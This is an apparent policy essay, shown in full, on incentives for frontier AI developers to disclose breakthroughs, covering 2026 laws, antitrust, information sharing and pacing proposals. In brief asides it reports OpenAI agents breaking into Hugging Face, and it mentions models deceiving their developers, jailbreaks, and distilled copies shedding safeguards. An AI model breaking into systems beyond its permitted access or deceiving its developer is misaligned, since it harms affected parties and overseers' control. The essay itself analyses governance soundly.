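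The law did little harm to inventors, probably because a published application usually leads to a patent. Frontier developers can rarely count on getting a patent for a training method. An 18-month deadline would also be very slow for AI, where even open-weight models catch up within months. If Alder had to publish its cheap training method 18 months after finding it, Birch would probably have caught up by other means, or the race would be over. The rule would then do Alder little harm and mainly benefit universities and smaller companies.

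### Bell's free patents

The 1956 decree against AT&T's Bell System came long after most of the inventions it covered. It barred Bell from industries other than telecommunications and gave other companies free use of 7,820 Bell patents, about 1.3% of all American patents in force. Anyone could already read the patents, so competitors gained permission to use Bell's technology rather than new information about it.

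*How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that other companies' patents cited Bell's 17% more often over the next five years as a result. Small and young companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Almost none of it was in telecommunications, the industry the government had wanted to open up. Bell still ran the telephone network and refused to connect telephones made by anyone other than its own subsidiary.

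Similarly, forcing a leading AI developer to share its methods could help companies in other fields more than small competitors that lack the computing power to use them. But Birch has its own computers and customers, so it would gain much more than the telephone makers Bell shut out did. Forcing Alder to share could therefore help Birch, its closest rival, the most.

### What AI laws require in December 2026

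California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require large developers to disclose some information about risk. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a recognised way to meet the AI Act's binding duties.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
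| Unreleased models | Summaries of the risks of internal use, sent to the state, normally every three months | Much as in California | Notice to the regulator when a model meant for the EU market passes a computing threshold, or will clearly do so |
| Training methods | Not covered | Not covered | Given to the regulator on request |
| Dangers | Public summary of risk assessments on release | Much as in California | Report to the regulator, normally before release, and a public summary where needed |
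| Serious incidents | Reported to the authorities within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reported to the state within 72 hours | Reported to the regulator within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Trade secrets | Developers may redact them from public documents but must explain why and keep the originals | Developers may redact them | The regulator must keep them confidential |
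| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Most of these disclosure duties apply when a company releases a model, which may be long after a breakthrough. California's summaries of the risks from using models internally can come earlier, and they matter most if the breakthrough is an AI that does research inside the company. But the developer writes them itself, and they describe catastrophic risk rather than progress. The state's public records law does not cover them, so rivals should learn nothing from them. In Europe, a developer that uses a model only for its own research may have to tell the regulator almost nothing until it sells the model.

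California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar break-in might not qualify.

A breakthrough in training efficiency could take a model outside California's law, which defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. If Alder's new method cut the training of its next model from 3 × 10²⁶ operations to 3 × 10²⁵ with no loss of capability, Alder would no longer have to publish the risk summary that the law requires when a company releases a frontier model. The model would still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 already fall outside California's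 definition.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by early December 2026, although members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a bipartisan draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

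Audits every six months could cover unreleased models, depending on what the auditors are allowed to see. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing example with an 11% yearly risk of disaster, cheating must be detected within eight months. The audits would just meet that limit if rivals learned the results promptly.

The FRONTIER Act came in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would also override state AI laws. After the Democrats won November's midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork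 of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard was possible.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for new laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that AI is advancing far faster than political institutions can respond. A November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. It also proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

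Evaluators inside a laboratory could see a breakthrough before the company released anything, and might learn about methods as well as dangers. Confidentiality rules would determine how much they could pass on. A law that let developers choose what to redact, as Anthropic did with METR's report, could leave outsiders with little of the evidence. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic would benefit if only large companies could afford to comply, but the plan would also open its own unreleased models to inspection.

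### Would developers test less?

A company that must report every danger it finds can avoid reporting by not testing for them. Suppose a test costs Alder 1 and has a 20% chance of finding a danger, and that fixing the danger early would save Alder 10. After its cost, the test is worth 1 to Alder on average. If Alder also has to publish the finding and loses 8 in bad publicity and lost business, the test is worth −0.6 and Alder skips it. If it has to tell only a regulator and loses 3, the test is worth 0.4 and Alder runs it.

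Bobtcheff and colleagues mention two theoretical papers, by Henry and by Herresthal, in which allowing private testing can work better than requiring open testing. Drug trials offer only weak evidence that firms avoid testing for fear of what they might find. After the Final Rule, cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight. But Cunningham and colleagues attribute this mainly to companies waiting for their rivals' results, not to this fear.

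The law could require developers to run tests as well as report the results. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a drug without first running trials. Outside testing would similarly give AI developers less choice about whether to investigate a danger, but only if the testers know to look for it. A developer's own staff will often be the first to suspect a new kind of danger, and the law cannot easily make them investigate it.

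### When secrecy might serve everyone better

Bobtcheff and colleagues showed that in a winner-take-all race between two firms, publishing failures can bring a risky launch forward even if the firms keep testing. The choice of disclosure rule matters more when there are more competitors. For a government that especially wants to prevent flawed launches, extra competitors are harmful if firms publish their failures but helpful if failures stay private. Paying firms to publish failures does not make them more careful, because the fear of being second still determines when they launch.

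This argument loses its force if the race is not winner-take-all, and the AI race in 2026 did not seem to be. A government could also require a minimum amount of testing before release, which would stop firms from launching as soon as their shared results looked good enough.

*Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2021) makes a different case for secrecy, which is that sharing a small improvement can leave everyone worse off. Suppose several laboratories share a technology that earns each of them 10 a year, and a laboratory that spends a year improving it gives up that 10. If one laboratory releases a small improvement that raises the earnings to 12, each laboratory now gives up 12 for a year of research. They all do less research, so the next improvement takes longer to arrive, and the loss from that delay can exceed the extra earnings.

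If firms in Curello's model are allowed to conceal their improvements, they refine them in secret until one firm has an improvement large enough to release. This is wasteful because nobody benefits from the hidden improvements and firms may duplicate one another's work. Firms still do better on average than under compulsory disclosure if there are enough of them and the size of improvements is uncertain enough.

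The firms in Curello's model all use the same technology and do not race one another, so the model fits laboratories that build on a common open-weight model better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic. A frontier developer hides a method to keep it from rivals, and Curello's model gives no reason to think that this kind of secrecy benefits everyone.

### Telling a regulator or telling everyone

Drug companies seeking FDA approval must give the agency all the relevant trial data, but they do not have to publish the results at that stage. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2008 study of antidepressants by Turner and colleagues, which found that 51% of the studies the FDA had used to make its decisions were positive, compared with 94% of those that were published. Doctors who relied on journals therefore saw almost none of the failures that the FDA could consider.

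If AI developers reported confidentially to a regulator, independent researchers could not check their claims, and makers of vulnerable software could not repair flaws unless the regulator passed on the warning. But developers would probably resist confidential reports less than public ones, because rivals learn nothing from them.

Developers will resist publication most strongly near the finish. Suppose winning the race is worth $10 billion to Alder, which is one step ahead of Birch. In the coin-toss race, publishing its latest method would cost Alder $880 million with ten steps left and $2.5 billion with one step left. California's maximum fine of $1 million could not force Alder to publish at either point. The EU's fine could reach €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, which might be enough early in the race but not at the end. If Alder instead told only a regulator,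 with a 2% chance of the method leaking to Birch, its expected loss would be at most $50 million.

The power to block a release is a stronger threat than a fine, because the developer could lose the market it is racing for. This threat worked for the FDA when companies wanted approval. But a developer that uses its best model only for its own research has no release to block, and a regulator without evaluators inside the company might not know that the model exists.

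## What makes firms share without being forced?

A regulator that doesn't know a model exists has to rely on the developer to disclose it. Alder will do so only if it expects to gain more than it loses. Governments, funders and the companies themselves can change that calculation by limiting what Birch learns, reducing the legal risk of cooperating, making winning or a hidden lead less valuable, or paying for openness.

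### Telling rivals in confidence

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some safety information privately. They belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023, and in March 2025 all of them signed a voluntary agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to break its safety rules
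- threats, such as groups trying to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously

The list does not include training methods. Frontier Model Forum members may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as designing tests or strengthening safeguards, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

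*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that the Forum's members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May, the Forum said these exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It gave no figures and no example of a member warning the others about an unreleased model.

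In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect Chinese companies that copy their models by distillation, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in the web article *Frontier Model Forum*. All three lose sales to cheap copies, so they would have had a commercial reason of their own to cooperate even if copying posed no danger. Copying is also dangerous because a distilled model can inherit the original's abilities without its safeguards, as the Forum's director told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026).

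Sceptics ask whether the Forum is an independent body or mainly good publicity. This is hard to check because the full agreement is not public and outsiders don't know whether anyone enforces it. The agreement at first covered only Forum members, which left out xAI and every Chinese developer, though the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies.

A more basic problem is that the Forum's members are one another's closest rivals. In Ding's model, a private channel helps because Alder can warn defenders without Birch finding out. The Forum instead keeps the information from the public and gives it to Birch. This hardly matters when the information is about a jailbreak. But if Alder reports that an unreleased model can now do research by itself, Birch learns how far Alder has got, and no rule about permitted uses can undo that. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its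 value once companies fear a competitive disadvantage.

### Telling a coordinator instead

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting channel that need not include rivals. The idea comes from software security, where someone who finds a flaw reports it privately so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. A developer or outside researcher who finds a dangerous AI capability would send the evidence to a central coordinator. The coordinator would decide which reports matter and pass them to defenders, such as the government agencies responsible for cybersecurity or disease control. Reporting could be voluntary, compulsory or both.

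The coordinator could tell the makers of vulnerable software what to fix without telling Birch whose model found the problem. Birch might still guess, since only a few companies could have built such a model. The coordinator would also become a target for spies, because it would have early information about every developer's most dangerous capabilities.

Many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Meserole, who advised Congress to improve these channels rather than build new ones. Meserole also asked for clear rules on when information that companies volunteer to an agency could become public. A developer would have reason to leave the most useful parts out of a report if it feared a journalist could obtain it through a records request.

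### Permission to cooperate

Companies also worry that cooperating with a competitor is illegal. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. A company that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused.

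The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced this risk for joint research. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and a venture that notifies the government is liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. Suppose a joint safety project would be worth $100 million to Alder but carries a 5% risk of losing a lawsuit over $1 billion of harm. Triple damages would cost Alder $150 million on average, so it would stay out. If the venture notified the government, the expected cost would fall to $50 million and Alder would join.

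The best-known research venture of that period was Sematech, which 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987 because they were losing ground to Japan. Until 1996, the government paid about half of Sematech's annual budget of roughly $200 million. In *High-tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared members with other American chip companies and estimated that joining led members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million. They took this as a sign that members were sharing results and duplicating less of each other's work. This evidence is indirect, though, since a company might also cut research because it expects the others to do it.

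Sematech originally planned to develop manufacturing processes, but its members competed on those. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research*, describe how it turned to improving the equipment that all of them bought from suppliers. Similarly, Branstetter and Sakakibara found in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002) that government-sponsored consortia in Japan did best when they concentrated on basic research, and somewhat worse when their members competed in the same markets. The equivalent in AI would be sharing safety tests and tools for monitoring models, but permission to cooperate will not persuade Alder to share a method that could win it the race.

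The 1984 Act also does nothing for an agreement to slow down, because its protection generally excludes deals that restrict members' other research. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, which is one of the kinds courts condemn automatically. The legal risk depends on the design:

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
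|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Easier to defend, but still resembles a joint restraint |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with one another | Serious |

The features that would make a pause work, such as a firm commitment, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating, would also prove an illegal agreement in court. Safety may not be a defense. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. A statute requiring the pause would largely remove the problem, because firms would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

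Ordinary safety cooperation is much less exposed to antitrust scrutiny, although Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), argued that fear of such scrutiny may discourage even joint testing and information sharing. Even so, an OpenAI executive said in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It is modelled on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan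 stalled inside the Trump administration.

Some critics think the companies exaggerate the legal problem to get special treatment. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Felstead wants an exemption, but only a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

### Making second place worth something

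Alder hides its methods because the winner takes the whole prize. If the loser got part of it, Alder would give up less by helping Birch. In the coin-toss race for a prize of 100, publishing with one step left makes Alder give up 25 to gain 12. If the winner had to give the loser 26, winning would be worth only 48 more than losing, and Alder would give up 12 by publishing, the same amount it gains. If the loser's share were any larger, Alder would publish at every stage.

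Giving money to the rival works better than giving it to anyone else. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggested that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extraordinary profits for the benefit of humanity. Such a donation would have to be 52, twice the payment to the rival, to change Alder's decision in the same way, because it makes winning less attractive without making losing any better.

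A licence can also give the loser an income, but Kim and Poggi's licences depend on patents that AI developers can rarely enforce. Without an enforceable patent, Birch won't pay for a method before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. Owning shares in a rival avoids this problem. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings reported by The New York Times, so it would have kept a little of the prize had Anthropic won. A formal deal between competitors to divide profits would look much like a cartel to an antitrust lawyer.

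Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition for commercial leadership affects the speed of an AI race. In the model, three laboratories choose how much computing to devote to making AI more capable. Going faster improves a laboratory's chance of leading but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. In the main example, the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

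In Gan's illustrative scenario, more than 90% of that difference in risk would disappear if arriving first no longer helped a laboratory win the prize. The figure falls to 69% if the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%. It is also lower if Gan makes each laboratory count the harm its speed does to the others before removing the advantage of arriving first. The result is partly built in, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that it produces the assumed speed.

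Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its advances immediately, the race would slow to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. This seems to contradict the usual fear that publishing speeds up a race. The slowdown would happen only if everyone published everything at once, because a laboratory that started alone would give away its lead.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

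In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It planned to work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

It is unclear how much the promise in OpenAI's Charter still matters. The Charter was a statement of intent rather than a contract with a rival, and OpenAI's April 2026 principles have moved the emphasis away from it.

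The Charter doesn't name anyone to judge how close the other project is to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or whether it is safe enough to deserve help, so OpenAI would presumably decide both. Companies can appoint an outside judge when money depends on the answer. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would check any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. But it is easier to check whether AGI has been built than to judge whether it is less than two years away.

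By late 2026 some observers might have thought Anthropic met the two-year test, since Mowshowitz's extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI could reply that it was just as close, and the promise applies only if the other project gets there first. Much less was at stake in the Navier–Stokes problem, but OpenAI's response to that rumour did not suggest that it wanted to assist a rival.

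Suppose Birch has made such a promise, and Alder has one step left to Birch's two. The prize is worth 100, but a race carries a 20% risk of a disaster that would destroy it. Birch has a 25% chance of finishing first, so racing is worth 60 to Alder and 20 to Birch, which Birch would give up by keeping its promise. If Birch helps Alder instead, the risk falls to 10% and the prize is worth 90 on average. Alder could then pay Birch more than 20 and still keep more than 60.

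The Charter has no provision for payment. Without payment, Birch gives up 20 to reduce the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth it only if Birch puts the harm from a disaster at more than 200, twice the prize. Some people at AI companies would put it far higher, but investors who had paid for Birch's computers might not. Birch could also persuade itself that Alder was too careless to be trusted with the prize.

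### Slowing down so that a lead counts for less

A hidden model is most valuable to its developer when it can help build the next one. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said that developers might have to pace their work so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

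*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-part plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part and has since begun working with evaluators.

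Amodei's November essay added a speed limit, a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei wants the law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days. According to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

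Competition explains much of the gap between 14 days and 60. Suppose Alder finishes a new model 30 days before Birch finishes an equally good one. If only Alder waits 14 days, it can still start using its model 16 days before Birch. If only Alder waits 60 days, Birch starts 30 days before Alder. If the law makes both wait 60 days, Alder keeps its 30-day head start.

A common wait therefore delays the point at which the lead starts to compound, but does not shrink the lead. It also gives evaluators time to find out that the model exists. The evaluators would have to tell somebody outside the company for the wait to make hidden leads less useful, because a developer that had not reported finishing a model could otherwise begin using it immediately.

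Other critics think the wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the plan a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China.

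A promise by a single company may achieve little, because when one laboratory in Gan's model adopts the safe pace, its rivals slow only partway to that pace. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties, so in the model each laboratory still gains as much from going faster.

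### Who benefits from a speed limit?

Opponents say that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic from competition. David Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences, months before he made the charge of regulatory capture. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries do well under safety regulation. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the danger to letting makers of brand-name drugs write approval rules so costly that no generic drug could reach the market. It warns that a government power to block models would harm open ones most.

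Smaller competitors have made a similar complaint about the planned standards body. The head of the Canadian company Cohere accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but objects to the industry policing itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning.

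The 30-day head start example partly supports this charge, because a wait that applies to everyone keeps the leader ahead. The charge applies less to Anthropic's voluntary steps, which delay Anthropic but not its competitors. A law could also limit incumbents' advantage by applying the wait only to developers at the frontier, so that a follower releasing an ordinary model would face no delay.

### Paying for openness

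Funders can make publication more valuable instead of making secrecy less valuable. The Frontier Model Forum has allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security, according to Meserole. That money can pay for work that would not otherwise happen, but it is small compared with the $2.5 billion that Alder would lose by publishing a full method when it is one step from a $10 billion prize.

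Prizes look more workable for research that mainly reduces harm. If a safety technique has a 1% chance of giving Birch the step it needs, publishing it costs Alder $25 million on average, and a $30 million prize would be enough. At a 10% chance, the prize would have to exceed $250 million. Somebody would have to estimate that chance before setting the prize, and Alder, which knows most about it, would have reason to exaggerate it. Prizes for warnings need even more care, because in Ding's model large rewards can provoke so much pursuit that accidents become more likely.

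Safety grants can also help by speeding up safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, faster progress in this research makes it easier for companies to hold back, because they give up less growth by waiting for it.

Firms may share responsible practices because doing so helps them recruit. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking recruits who had joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. After a few had done so, he says, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of a strategy that flatters Anthropic, but it is plausible, since frontier developers compete fiercely for researchers. The incentive might weaken near a breakthrough, because a company that expected AI to do most of its research within a year would have less reason to care about next year's recruits.

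### What still works one step from the finish

The hardest test for each of these measures is a developer that believes it is about to win and that its rival could still overtake it. From most to least likely to survive the test, they are:

| Measure | Effect on Alder with one step left |
|---|---|
| A legal wait for every frontier developer, with evaluators inside | Still works if the evaluators know about the model, because Alder has no choice |
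| Profit sharing under a binding contract | Still works, if the contract survives an antitrust challenge |
| Confidential warnings to a government or coordinator | Still work for dangers, provided leaks are rare |
| Grants, prizes and credit | Work for safety research that gives Birch little help |
| Sharing among rivals through the Forum | Works for jailbreaks and outside threats, but not for signs of progress |
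| Antitrust clearance | Removes an obstacle but gives Alder no new reason to share |
| An unpaid promise to assist a rival | Probably fails, unless Alder fears disaster more than it wants the prize |

The legal wait comes first partly because it isn't voluntary. Of the measures companies could adopt on their own, profit sharing changes the incentive most, but no frontier developers are known to have agreed to it. Confidential reporting is less ambitious and much easier to start.

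The timing of a contract matters as much as the choice of measure. If Alder and Birch are level, each expects to win 50, and still does under a contract that gives the loser 26. Once Alder has one step left and Birch has two, the same contract would lower what Alder expects from 75 to 62, so Alder would refuse to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI were close to level on public tests in the autumn of 2026, which was a good time to negotiate. But either might have had a hidden model that put it ahead, and a company that knew this would have had the same reason to refuse as Alder.
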